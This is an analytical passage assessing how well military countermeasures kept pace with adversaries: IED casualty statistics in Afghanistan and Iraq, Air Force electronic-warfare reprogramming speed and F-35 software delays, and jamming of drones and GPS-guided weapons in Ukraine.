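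That does not rule out that coalition troops became safer. In the appendix's simplest estimate, their casualty rate per explosion rose by just under one percentage point over the whole period, but the margin of error extends from a fall of about six points to a rise of about eight. A six-point fall from 30 percent would have spared many soldiers, and this test might not have detected it.

The appendix also argues that unreported attacks would not affect the results, because the study uses rates and not totals. This is true only if the unreported attacks resemble the recorded ones. If Afghan units increasingly failed to report explosions that hurt nobody, for example, their casualty rate would appear to rise. Conversely, the appendix suggests that Afghan units may have hidden casualties while officials were judging whether their districts were ready for the handover, in which case the true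 rise was steeper.

A larger problem is that the test of explosions does not separate bombs by who was searching for them. Shell's figures, which show an improving find rate, stop at the end of 2011, just before Afghan forces took the lead. If Afghan forces found fewer bombs than coalition troops, the national rate could have stayed flat even as coalition troops improved. The two sets of figures may therefore be compatible.

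At least one district had a success that the national average doesn't show. In Panjwai, west of Kandahar, more than half of planted bombs exploded in 2007, but only about a quarter did by 2012 or 2013. Trebbi and colleagues attribute this to residents turning against the Taliban, since bombers depend on neighbours not revealing where the bombs are. The find rate began to improve years before the number of attacks fell, so it gave an earlier sign of success. The bombs that did explode were no less dangerous than before, and by one estimate they became more dangerous to coalition troops, so casualties per explosion would have been a poor guide to who was winning in Panjwai.

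#### The model behind the test

Trebbi and colleagues set out their idea of learning in a mathematical model. Insurgents have a stock of attacking capability, A, and the government has a stock of defensive capability, D. In each period t they invest i and j respectively, and

Aₜ = αAₜ₋₁ + γDₜ₋₁ + iₜ

Dₜ = αDₜ₋₁ + ρAₜ₋₁ + jₜ.

Here α is the fraction of old capability that remains useful. The insurgents learn from the government's existing defences at rate γ, and the government learns from the insurgents' existing attacks at rate ρ. An attack succeeds with probability A / (A + D), so if A is 2 and D is 3, it succeeds 40 percent of the time.

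In a version with two periods, each side divides a fixed budget between them as well as it can. The success rate then stays constant only if

ρ / γ = (government's budget / insurgents' budget)².

If ρ / γ is higher than this, the insurgents' success rate rises, even though a high ρ means that the government learns quickly. Insurgents who face a quick learner have a reason to hold back at first, to avoid teaching it too much, and to invest more later.

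In the model, a government with ten times the insurgents' budget must learn 100 times as fast as they do for the success rate to stay flat. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of insurgents who adapted quickly and cheaply. The model also implies that success in the second period equals the insurgents' share of the two budgets combined. With a ten-to-one difference, that would be 9 percent, far below the 46 percent of planted bombs that exploded. Budgets in the model need not correspond to dollars, but Trebbi and colleagues did not measure them in any other unit, nor did they measure the learning rates. The model shows how two sides that both improve can reach a stable balance. The flat trend is consistent with such a balance but is weak evidence for this particular model of it.

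### Fatal days as an arms race

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked at how often coalition troops died, not at how well each bomb worked. JIEDDO helped to fund the research. It defined a fatal day as one on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a particular province, and it described the intervals between fatal days with the formula

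τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ,

where τ₁ is the first interval and τₙ is the nth. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth is 50 days, the tenth is about 32 days (100 divided by the square root of 10), and the hundredth is 10 days. If b is zero the intervals stay the same, and if it is negative they get longer.

The model's name comes from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The insurgents are the Red Queen, and the coalition is a "Blue King" who chases her. On each fatal day one of them gains a step, as if by coin toss. After n tosses, the typical size of the lead is proportional to the square root of n. If the frequency of fatal days rises in proportion to the insurgents' lead, the intervals between them are inversely proportional to the square root of n, so b is 0.5. If the coalition never responded, the Red Queen would gain a step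 every time and b would be 1, while b would be close to zero if the coalition quickly matched every advance.

Johnson and colleagues fitted the formula to each Afghan province with enough fatal days, using data from 2001 to the summer of 2010. The values of b were widely scattered around 0.5. They were also closely related to the first interval:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25,

with an R² of 0.9, which means that this line accounts for about 90 percent of the variation between provinces. For a province with a first interval of 100 days, it gives a b of 0.57 and a tenth interval of about 27 days. Using only the first interval, Johnson and colleagues predicted the timing of later fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah fairly well, in some cases years ahead. Even their worst predictions had the right order of magnitude.

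The close fit between provinces is weaker evidence than it looks. It is mathematically equivalent to all the fitted curves passing near one point, an interval of about 24 days at around the 12th or 13th fatal day. In a line fitted to scattered data, an error that makes the starting value too high also tends to make the decline too steep. Unrelated provinces with similar average intervals could therefore produce much the same pattern.

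The coin-toss explanation is also hard to refute because it can fit so many different results. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to include, and Johnson and colleagues explain these as places where the Blue King was ahead. The explanation can also fit values of b far from 0.5 if the coin tosses influence one another. In Iraq, the intervals began to lengthen around the time of the 2007 troop surge, and the main comparison uses only the data from before then. A negative b can describe the reversal, but the model did not predict when it would happen.

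More troops on the roads could also shorten the intervals by giving the bombers more targets. Johnson and colleagues reply that the dates of troop increases and other major events fit the pattern badly, and that in Iraq fatal days became rarer after troop numbers rose. This is a reasonable answer about troop numbers, but insurgents can also shorten the intervals by planting more bombs of the same quality. Fatal days in Afghanistan would then become more frequent while the effectiveness of each bomb stayed flat, as it did in the declassified records.

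### Sorting out the causes

The sharpest change in either war came in Iraq in mid-2007. According to the U.S. Army article on IED strategy, attacks did not begin to decline until July 2007, despite heavy spending on technical countermeasures the year before. They then fell from about 100 a day to about 60. Shell dates the start of the decline to June, six months into a surge that increased American troop numbers by 15 percent. That same month, more Sunni tribesmen began working with American forces against the insurgents, in a movement that became known as the Awakening.

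The table matches each possible cause to the quantity it should have changed.

| Possible cause | Most likely effect | Difficulty in measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | Fewer casualties per explosion | Bombers can build larger bombs |
| Jammers | Fewer explosions | A jammed bomb that nobody finds leaves no record |
| Raids on bomb makers | Fewer or cruder bombs | Raids increased at the same time as the surge and the Awakening |
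| More troops | Fewer bombs, if troops control more ground | More troops also means more targets |
| Foot patrols | More tips from residents, but more casualties per explosion | The two effects work against each other |
| Sunni Awakening | Fewer bombers and more tips | It began while the surge was under way |
| Handover to Afghan forces | Fewer coalition casualties | Afghan forces take the casualties instead |

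Armour and jammers are poor explanations for the fall in attacks in Iraq, because neither directly stops anyone from planting a bomb. They could discourage bombers over time, but troops had used both for years before attacks fell. They are more likely to explain the rise in attacks per casualty, and Shell credits them with it.

The fall in the number of attacks was probably due to the surge, the Awakening and the raids, but their effects are very hard to separate. In the 18 months around the surge, JIEDDO supported operations that killed or captured 691 people whom the military classed as "high-value terrorists". Trebbi and colleagues' winter figures offer some indirect support for raids. If a smaller share of bombs exploded in winter because the most skilled bombers were away in Pakistan, capturing such people should have a similar effect, though the weather may also have contributed to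 the drop. Shell does not try to estimate how much each factor contributed, but judges that the bomb threat in Iraq receded only when American forces made progress against the insurgency itself.

From 2010, the surge in Afghanistan sent more soldiers out of their armoured vehicles to work on foot among the population, which initially caused a sharp rise in bomb casualties. The vehicles, however, had kept troops at a distance from residents who might have told them where the bombs were. Experience in Panjwai suggests that foot patrols can help troops find a larger share of bombs, but the patrols there came with aid, a major American offensive and a population tired of the war, so it is unclear how much the patrols themselves contributed.

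Coalition casualties later fell largely because Afghan troops had replaced coalition troops on the roads. Afghan forces took the lead in 2012, and the share of coalition casualties caused by bombs fell from 60 percent to 40 percent. In the same year, bomb attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124 percent. A count of American casualties alone would have made the handover look like a success against IEDs.

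War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025) suggests that better training may have reduced casualties more than any other measure. That is plausible, since soldiers found so many bombs by eye, but the article gives no figures that separate the effect of training from that of other measures.

### A test of one secret tactic

In the summer of 2004 a Marine officer at a base in Arizona asked analysts from CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the American military, whether a secret tactic against roadside bombs in Iraq was saving lives. The tactic was expensive and at risk of cancellation. The officer had four months of data on when bombs had exploded, with and without the tactic in effect. Other experts had told him that nobody could count explosions that had not happened.

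CNA's *Counter-IED Analysis* describes how one of the analysts, Ed Michlovich, got round this. He removed the data for every period when the tactic was in effect. A computer then filled the gaps by drawing repeatedly from the remaining data, producing 1,000 versions of what might have happened without the tactic.

As an invented example of such a test, suppose troops used a tactic for 100 hours and 12 bombs exploded in that time. The computer fills those 100 hours with data from the unprotected periods, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the 1,000 versions average 20 explosions and only ten have 12 or fewer, luck is unlikely to explain the low number.

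Repeated runs of Michlovich's test produced more explosions than had actually occurred while the tactic was in effect. He took the result to General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, and recommended expanding the tactic. The military tripled the tactic's scope in Iraq.

CNA's account of its own success does not give the size of the effect, and the test had limits. The protected periods were not chosen at random. The comparison understated the tactic's benefit if commanders used it when they expected trouble, and overstated it if they used it at quieter times. Bombers might also have waited until the tactic stopped, which would have shifted explosions from the protected periods to the others and made the tactic look more effective than it was. Four months of data also could not show how long the tactic would keep working.

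Still, Michlovich had a record of when a particular countermeasure was in use, which the larger studies lacked. Trebbi and colleagues spent more than two years trying to get similar data for Afghanistan declassified before accepting that it was too sensitive.

### Failure, or running to stand still

Without such data, a flat trend has at least two explanations. For example, 45 percent of bombs might explode until a new detector cuts the figure to 30 percent. The bombers then change their design, and within a few months the figure is back to 45 percent. If this happens every year for nine years, the long-run trend is flat, but it would also be flat if none of the detectors had ever worked. Stopping the updates would leave troops in growing danger in the first case, but would save money without causing more deaths in the second.

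The simple model of alternating moves also shows that if both sides become twice as fast, the share of time protected does not change. A force can therefore improve every year without any improvement in its casualty figures.

Several cases fit the idea that each side keeps adapting to the other. Trebbi and colleagues cite the Nyala, an armoured vehicle that Canadian troops used in Afghanistan. It initially resisted the Taliban's bombs, so the Taliban began stacking anti-tank mines, which could destroy it. When coalition forces brought in large numbers of metal detectors, the Taliban made bombs with little or no metal, and in 2010 the Americans sent ground-penetrating radar to find those. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues also report short dips in an otherwise flat coalition casualty rate. Such dips would be expected if countermeasures worked for a while, but nobody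 has matched them to the arrival of particular equipment. Trebbi and colleagues concede in the draft that their evidence for insurgent learning is indirect, and that very inefficient spending could also explain the results.

Comparing forces over the same period is more informative than looking at the trend. After allowing for place, season and date, the 2017 paper's figures imply that an explosion was about 26 percentage points less likely to cause a casualty when it hit coalition troops than when it hit Afghan army units without coalition support. The Afghans generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. Differences in their missions and in the bombs they met may explain part of the gap, but armour very likely explains some of it too. The better explanation of the trend is therefore that armour helped, but the enemy's adaptations offset the benefit. The Afghan records are much less informative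 about jammers and detectors, because they do not show which patrols carried them.

The 2018 draft roughly estimates that spending on the defence prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties. It assumes that without new equipment, coalition casualty rates would have risen as fast as those of the Afghan police, whose equipment changed little. The draft values each soldier spared at $10 million and puts the spending at $80 billion or more. The benefit was about 10 percent of the cost if each attack would have hurt one soldier, and about 15 percent if each would have hurt 1.5 on average.

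These percentages could be wrong in either direction. The 849 attacks are all explosions that would have hurt someone, so the estimate leaves out every bomb that better equipment helped troops find or jam. The $80 billion probably includes equipment sent to Iraq, since JIEDDO's own budgets from 2004 to 2010 came to only about $19 billion, while the benefits are for Afghanistan alone. Both problems make the spending look worse than it was. However, the draft also values preventing a wound as highly as preventing a death, which makes the spending look better. The police are an imperfect comparison too, because their work probably became more dangerous as coalition troops withdrew, which would exaggerate how much the coalition's equipment helped.

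## Combat aircraft threat data since 2015

The Afghan records show what bombs did to troops, but not which countermeasures the troops were using. For American combat aircraft, the public evidence covers the updates much better than the harm they prevent. In 2023, Vedula and colleagues published a list of how long each step of an update takes, compiled from interviews in 2021. The times they give for writing new data and code come from this list.

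| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process the recording automatically | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| Analyse the signal | At once if automatic, otherwise 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Store the results where others can find them | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Work out how equipment can recognise the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
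| Write new threat data | Under a week | 6 months | The intelligence never arrives |
| Write new code | F-16: 6 months | F-16: 1 year; F-35: 6 months | F-16: 3 years |
| Test the update | F-16: 9 months | F-16: 1 year; F-35: 6 months | F-16: 2 years; F-35: 1 year |
| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The researchers asked specialists in each step to describe a good, an ordinary and a bad case, rather than timing anyone at work. For threat data, the good case was an emergency change for a single radar, and the ordinary case was the regular cycle of updates.

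Excluding testing, the shortest times for the steps in a data update add up to roughly two weeks. The average times add up to more than seven months, even if the signal has already been recorded. Six months of that goes on writing the library entry, which seems long for an entry that may contain only a few new numbers. Much of the time is probably spent waiting for the next scheduled block of updates. RAND's interviewees also complained of too few specialists, and the computers that simulate threats were slow and scarce. Some intelligence took months to reach the database that programmers use.

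The nine-month minimum for testing probably applies only to code. Vedula and colleagues write elsewhere that testing new threat data takes hours. New code takes far longer to test because engineers have to show the whole aircraft is still secure and safe to fly, even if they changed only one function.

In a war, specialised intelligence aircraft could not fly close to enemy missiles, so the best recordings of new radar modes would come from fighters and bombers. Many of these aircraft cannot record what their receivers detect. On others, the manufacturer's contract gives it control of the data, or secrecy rules keep the data from the analysts who need it.

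Automation would help less than one might expect, because speeding up one step mostly lengthens the queue at the next, and some steps are physical. For example, ground crews may have to remove hazardous equipment from the aircraft before loading new software and then refit it, which takes hours. Several experts thought automating the existing process might make it up to ten times faster.

### How fast an update has to be

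Vedula and colleagues also estimated how fast updates need to be in four situations.

| | Less capable opponent | Most capable opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing in peacetime | A year or more | Weeks to months |
| Crisis or combat | Hours to days | A few minutes at most |

These limits come from interviews, official doctrine and invented scenarios, so they are judgements rather than measurements. By these limits, an average data update is fast enough only for a less capable opponent in peacetime. An emergency update, which takes about two weeks, would also be fast enough to prepare for a capable opponent, but it is too slow for combat against any opponent.

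For the most agile threats, the researchers want updates within seconds to minutes, because they expect enemy radars to change that quickly. They also note that if one aircraft finds a missile site, commanders can share the information and coordinate a response within a few dozen minutes without changing any threat library. A threat library update that takes longer than that adds little to the mission in progress.

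If a radar changes its signal several times while an aircraft is in range, a centre in Florida cannot send updates fast enough, and the aircraft's own equipment has to adapt. But if the enemy introduces a new mode and keeps using it for a week, an overnight update protects the aircraft for most of that week. The need for updates within minutes therefore depends on how often the enemy can and does change its signals, and not just on how modern its radars are.

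### The three-hour goal

In 2021 the Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, headquartered at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to speed up this work. The wing reprograms more than 70 electronic warfare systems of very different ages. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) quotes the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, as saying the Air Force had updated F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers every three months. Koslov wanted the wing to be able to do it in three hours, a goal he called a "moonshot".

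Within those three hours, a front-line unit must send its recordings to Eglin, where engineers, with help from machine learning, must work out what has changed and how existing equipment should respond. They must then write the new data in a different format for each type of aircraft and send it to units around the world. The recordings could run to terabytes, and Koslov said in 2023 that no network could move that much data from the front so quickly.

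Koslov did not expect to fix everything at this speed. On the first night of a war with China, the wing would have to pick the most dangerous new threats and deal with them before the second night. He also rejected posting programmers to every island airfield in the Pacific. A central team can use recordings from one F-35 to update many other types of aircraft.

The wing had already been trying out a faster wartime process. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, an article by Aronson, one of the wing's press officers, describes a "risk matrix" for balancing speed against technical review, which programmers use to tell commanders how much risk comes with a new data file. One squadron tested parts of the process at several exercises. Accepting less review can make sense, since a commander who expects to lose aircraft the next night may prefer a hurried file to none. But a hurried entry can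 also make aircraft worse at recognising radars that have not changed.

The wing held its first internal exercise, Rapid Raven, in early 2024. Aronson reports in *Rapid Raven 24-1* that it began with an emergency request to the wing for data on a complex new emitter. The planners chose threats in several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need new data. Staff recorded how long their work took, but the article gives no times.

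That June, Koslov said that more than half of the 70-plus systems were "near or underneath" the three-hour deadline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*. Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, reports the same remark as "at or below" three hours, which is a stronger claim because "near" could mean four hours or eight. Koslov attributed most of the improvement to better procedures, not new technology. He also said that many of the systems have unique elements and common technical standards would make them easier to update.

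A count of systems also doesn't show how much of the Air Force's fighting strength is in the faster half, and the F-35 may not be in it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* quotes an October 2024 Navy press release on the squadron that writes the F-35's threat data. According to the release, the squadron had "cut days off" the timeline for Marine Corps F-35s and had helped to halve the time needed to produce the data. If halving the time saved days, producing the data still took days. But the release may have been describing routine updates, and an emergency update could be much faster.

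Colonel Larry Fenner, who took command of the wing in July 2024, declined to say how long updates took at that time. Engineers still examined recordings after aircraft landed to find out what had changed. Fenner most wanted a tool that would pick out unfamiliar signals automatically. He had seen promising products at a trade show but was "not sold yet", and his wing could only recommend a purchase.

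In September 2025, Fenner reported that the wing had in some cases halved the time it took to reprogram waveforms, the signals its equipment transmits to disrupt an enemy's (Breaking Defense, *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development*, 2025). The article does not say how long reprogramming took before. Updating threat libraries is a different task, and faster waveform reprogramming does not show that the wing could do it faster too.

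### Three hours or six months

Six months is about 1,460 times as long as three hours. Better procedures could hardly have sped up the work that much in three years, especially if the experts RAND interviewed were right that automation might make it ten times faster. Most of the difference must come from the two figures measuring different things.

| | Three-hour goal | RAND's estimates |
|---|---|---|
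| Start | A unit has detected the threat (in Rapid Raven, the wing has received an emergency request) | Somebody tries to record the signal |
| End | The wing sends out the new data | Ground crews load the data onto aircraft |
| Threats | The few most dangerous | One radar in an emergency (best case), or routine updates (average) |
| Testing | Possibly less review, with a warning about the risk | Hours for data, months for code |
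| Code | Not included | Estimated separately |

The most important difference is how much priority the update gets. RAND's six-month average is for routine updates in an ordinary year. Fenner said reprogramming had historically worked on an "industrial model", with updates once or twice a year, so the average largely reflects that schedule. The three-hour goal is for a wartime emergency, when the wing can drop its other work.

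Other emergency figures are a fairer comparison for the three hours. RAND's interviewees said that writing urgent data could take less than a week, and the Air Force's official goal was already to release an emergency fix within 24 hours of validating the need for it. Cutting 24 hours to three would be a large, eightfold improvement, but Koslov's contrast with quarterly updates and the magazine's "from weeks to hours" make it look much larger.

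Cutting the wing's work from 24 hours to three would matter more if the other steps were also fast. Suppose, as an invented example, that an enemy uses a new radar mode for 20 days before anybody notices, and that loading the fix takes 48 hours. The faster work would cut the total update time from 23 days to just over 22. Now suppose that the enemy reveals the mode on the first night by shooting at somebody, a report reaches Eglin within an hour, and ground crews load the data in six hours. The update time would then fall from 31 hours to ten, and the aircraft would have the new data before the second night.

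Koslov was planning for a war that starts like the second example, where three hours would be very valuable. In peacetime, the wing would probably gain more from noticing new signals sooner, which may be why Fenner put a tool for that at the top of his list.

### The update that nobody loaded

At Red Flag, a large Air Force exercise in Nevada, a unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from its threat library and "lost" several aircraft on the first day. Intelligence staff sent their recordings to experts at Eglin, who returned new data before the next mission. But the unit did not know it had an update, Koslov told Breaking Defense in 2023, so its pilots flew with the old data and "got schwacked again". On the third day the unit loaded the new data, and this time the threat did not beat it.

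The experts had finished their work overnight, but the process failed at the last step, when the unit had to learn about the file and load it. If the exercise had measured only the time until Eglin sent the data, it would have counted as a success, even though the unit lost aircraft for a second day.

Vedula and colleagues had identified this weakness in 2021. After a general notice, units have to fetch the file themselves and decide whether it applies to their aircraft and region. A junior officer who has never done this, or who cannot get onto the classified network that day, can delay the whole process. This is easier to fix than most of the delays in RAND's table. The official process already asks units to report when they have loaded an update, so somebody at Eglin could telephone any unit that has not reported.

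The results from the third day suggest that the new data worked, but the pilots had met the same threat twice by then and may have flown differently. The organisers had also set up the threat themselves. A real enemy's new mode might take longer to understand, or might need a change to the code.

### A known missile and an unknown signal

During real operations in 2022, F-35s failed to recognise a Russian SA-20 missile system, and airmen then updated the jets' threat data. Twelve of the jets had reached Germany on 16 February, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they went home in early May. If airmen reloaded the data during that deployment, as the account in Defense News implies, the update took less than 12 weeks. That limit is too loose to show whether the Air Force was working at the speed of RAND's emergency estimate or close to the later three-hour goal.

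The diagnosis was easier because intelligence reports had placed an SA-20 at that location. The same signal from an unknown site would have been much harder to interpret.

The border flights also gave the Americans time, because the jets could record the signal and return later with better data. In a war, the missile crew might not have used the new mode until it was ready to fire. If this was a war reserve mode, the Russians revealed it for no military benefit, although they may have learned something about how the F-35s behaved.

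### Why code takes longer

Countering the SA-20 required only new data. An F-35 that needs new code may wait years, according to the annual reports of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The table combines figures from DOT&E's report for 2020 and its *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the budget year that ended in September 2025.

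| Code release | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | First test flight | Reached combat units | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | May 2019 | July 2020 | About 13 months |
| 30R05 | 4 | At least 7 | November 2019 | Never | – |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | August 2020 | September 2021 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | April 2021 | May 2022 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | December 2021 | Not by September 2025 | More than 45 months |

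The programme had planned a new release every six months. The aircraft's functions are closely connected, so a change to one often broke another, and there were too few laboratories and test aircraft to catch the faults early. DOT&E (2024) found that trying to keep the six-month pace had delayed new capabilities compared with the programme's original schedule. The programme lengthened the cycle to a year, starting with 30R08, but that release took far longer than a year.

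In February 2024, the test pilots' organisation halted testing of 30R08 because it was unstable and had two critical faults. Limited testing resumed that October, and full combat-style trials began only in September 2025. During the 2025 budget year, the testers reported 17 more faults, six of them in the most serious category. Many of these faults affected functions that had worked in earlier releases.

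The programme was also writing code for a new set of onboard computers. By the end of September 2025, the American services had received 158 jets with these computers, but none was ready for combat. New electronic warfare equipment for later aircraft will need another software release. If only this equipment can handle a threat, the services therefore can't counter it until they have both the hardware and the code to run it.

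Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, responded to one of DOT&E's reports by saying that the report's information was out of date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. An annual report can miss recent fixes, but that does not explain the delay to 30R08, which missed its planned release date of March 2023 by at least two and a half years.

Programmers can answer many new signals with data alone, so these delays do not mean that the Air Force needs 45 months to answer a new radar. But when the answer requires code, the fix can take that long because it has to ship with the many other changes in the release, including new weapons and repairs to unrelated faults. In the same 45 months, programmers working at RAND's average pace could have written seven data updates one after another.

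Marine Corps F-35s flew combat missions in the 2026 war with Iran using the older computers and software, according to 19FortyFive's *Pentagon Finds F-35 Delivered No New Combat Capability in 2024*. Programmers could have given those jets new data on Iranian radars, but only data that the older software could handle. The article does not report whether the jets met signals missing from their data.

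### Testing the F-35's threat data

The F-35 depends heavily on its threat data, which helps direct its sensors and identify what they find. The United States Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin writes a separate set of data for each region where the jets might fight, and another for testing and training. The laboratory's programming tools work only with particular code releases, so every new release or change of equipment adds to the work. If there were three configurations of the jet and five regions, for example, one new radar mode could require 15 updated sets of data.

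Before releasing new threat data, engineers feed simulated radar signals into the aircraft's electronic warfare equipment. They must send many signals at once to test whether the data will work where many radars are transmitting. In 2014 the F-35 programme's own study recommended 16 to 20 high-quality signal channels for each of the laboratory's test lines. Each line had three until 2019, when an upgrade raised the number to eight. Some of the test equipment also could not reproduce the way signals reach the sensors in flight.

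DOT&E had been complaining about this for years. In an early report, it described "cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware". Better tools arrived in 2018, but in its report for 2019 DOT&E still found that the laboratory could not fully test its data under realistic stress. The following year, the F-35 programme cut its funding for flight tests of new data, so engineers had to rely on the laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate.

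Later reports contain less about the laboratory's equipment. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2021 recommended that the programme finish deciding what the laboratory would need to support the new computers. The report of the same title for 2024 said that testers had begun looking for ways to break into the laboratory's own systems. This is a sensible check, because an intruder who altered the threat data there could affect every aircraft that loaded it. The 2025 report has no findings on the laboratory, so it does not show whether the shortage of signal channels persists.

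This makes it hard to judge the faster production the Navy announced in 2024. The laboratory could write data in half the time without getting any better at testing whether the data works against many radars at once.

Squadrons cannot easily check for themselves either. The Air Force's Combat Shield team visits units to test their electronic warfare equipment, but Koslov said in 2023 that it had no way to assess the F-35. The aircraft's requirements had not included such a check. "We're actually unable to say how ready we are at any given moment," he said.

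## Drones and jamming in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

A drone pilot in Ukraine knows that jamming has worked as soon as the video feed breaks up, whereas an F-35 squadron may be unable to check whether its threat data works. Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of drones at each other every day, so both armies get this feedback constantly. They can also act on it quickly, because most of the aircraft they fly are cheap and uncrewed.

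### How a jammer stops a drone

Most small attack drones need a radio link that carries the pilot's commands out and the camera's picture back. Larger drones and guided bombs usually find their way by GPS or another satellite system. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington said in Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024) that satellite navigation is relatively straightforward to jam. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very faint when they arrive.

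A jammer often has the advantage on the control link too, because it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose that a pilot is 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it. The jammer is 20 times as close, so its signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong. A drone attacking a vehicle that carries a jammer therefore tends to lose its pilot's signal in the last seconds of the flight.

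Spoofing, a subtler method than jamming, sends the drone a false signal that it accepts as real, such as a wrong position or a fake command. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" whose unit uses both methods. Some drones turn back when they lose their signal and resume their course when it returns, so his soldiers switch the jamming on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also make some drones fall to the ground by sending them a false command.

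Jammers in Ukraine face the same trade-off as those over Korea, because covering more frequencies takes more power. The magazine feature *The Invisible Russia-Ukraine Battlefield* reports that covering a larger area also takes more power. A jammer small enough for a vehicle therefore has to leave some frequencies open, and a drone pilot can look for them.

### Why cheap drones are easy to change

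The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using goggles that show its camera feed. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, reports that more than 500 Ukrainian companies built 4.5 million of them in 2025, up from about 5,000 built by seven companies in 2022. Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

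At that rate an army replaces its drones very quickly. A workshop can fit a different radio to the next batch, and the enemy will soon have destroyed many of the old drones. The workshop can also test a new idea in combat, since a failure loses a drone but doesn't kill a pilot. One soldier told Molloy that his unit had modified an ordinary camera drone to fly 15 kilometres out and back, instead of three, as long as nobody jammed it.

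Like drones, guided shells carry no crew, but they are much harder to change. Their electronics sit inside a casing that has to survive being fired from a gun, and soldiers can't open it to fit another radio. The army usually has to wait for the manufacturer to make changes. Aircraft can take even longer to update, as the delays to the F-35's code showed.

### Western satellite-guided weapons

Ukraine's military command wrote confidential assessments of American guided weapons between autumn 2023 and April 2024, and The Washington Post reported on them in May 2024.

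| Weapon | Early results | After Russian jamming | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | More than 50% hit in early 2023 | Under 10% within months | The United States stopped supplying it in late 2023 |
| JDAM, a guidance kit for aircraft bombs | Successful on arrival in February 2023 | Hit rate fell within weeks | Improved guidance in May 2023 |
| GBU-39 small bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit, from November 2023 | No fall reported | None needed |
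| Ground-launched version of the GBU-39 | Ineffective in tests | – | Americans still working on changes in May 2024 |
| Guided rockets from HIMARS launchers | Precise in 2022 | Misses of 15 metres or more | Extra location equipment; drone attacks on jammers first |

At a hit rate of 50 percent, gunners need an average of two Excalibur shells for each hit, and at 10 percent they need ten. The Ukrainians based these rates on observed strikes. They warned that gunners later fired far fewer shells and that many of those went unobserved, so the fall was large but its exact size is uncertain. Jamming may not have been the only cause, because guided shells from other countries, including some that did not use GPS, also became less effective and nobody could explain why.

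The Excalibur shell's earlier reputation is a poor baseline. The U.S. Army's *Picatinny's GPS-guided Excalibur artillery round deemed 'amazingly accurate' by troop* quotes a soldier who reported a 92 percent success rate. That was one soldier's experience in an earlier war, and he counted any round that had an effect on its target as a success.

The JDAM shows most clearly how each side responded to the other. During the first weeks of jamming, bombs missed by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, discusses leaked American documents that pointed to the same problem. The manufacturer and the Pentagon delivered a more jam-resistant version about three months after the bomb's debut. Russian forces responded by jamming more over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

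The repair therefore took up to three months, and the Russians took about two months to weaken it. The bombs hit more than 60 percent of their targets for much of the year, although the simple model of alternating moves implies that they would have worked only about 40 percent of the time. Jamming reached only some places at some times, so even a weapon with an unrepaired weakness remained partly effective.

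Of the two officials who spoke about HIMARS rockets, one called them "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, while the other described a miss of ten metres, which would matter against a bridge. The written assessments did not cover these rockets, and Kyiv still rated them as effective. The second account is probably closer to the truth, since an army that thought the rockets useless is unlikely to have kept asking for help with them.

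It is also unclear why the air-dropped GBU-39 did so well. The assessments credited its small size, which makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept, but size does not explain why its satellite receiver kept working. The bomb had also been in Ukraine for only about five months when the assessments ended.

Some of Ukraine's other responses to jamming avoided satellite navigation. Its command asked for old unguided cluster rockets, which jammers cannot affect and which scatter bomblets widely enough to make up for poor aim. British Storm Shadow missiles were less vulnerable because they also compare the ground below with a stored map. Powerful jammers reveal their position when they transmit, and the Ukrainians sometimes sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets.

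Ukrainian officials complained that bureaucracy kept them from the engineers who could fix the weapons. An American official denied this and said solutions had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. William LaPlante, who ran the Pentagon's purchasing, said that when a new weapon disappoints soldiers in combat, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." If a manufacturer takes three months to repair a weapon, soldiers may not want to try it again.

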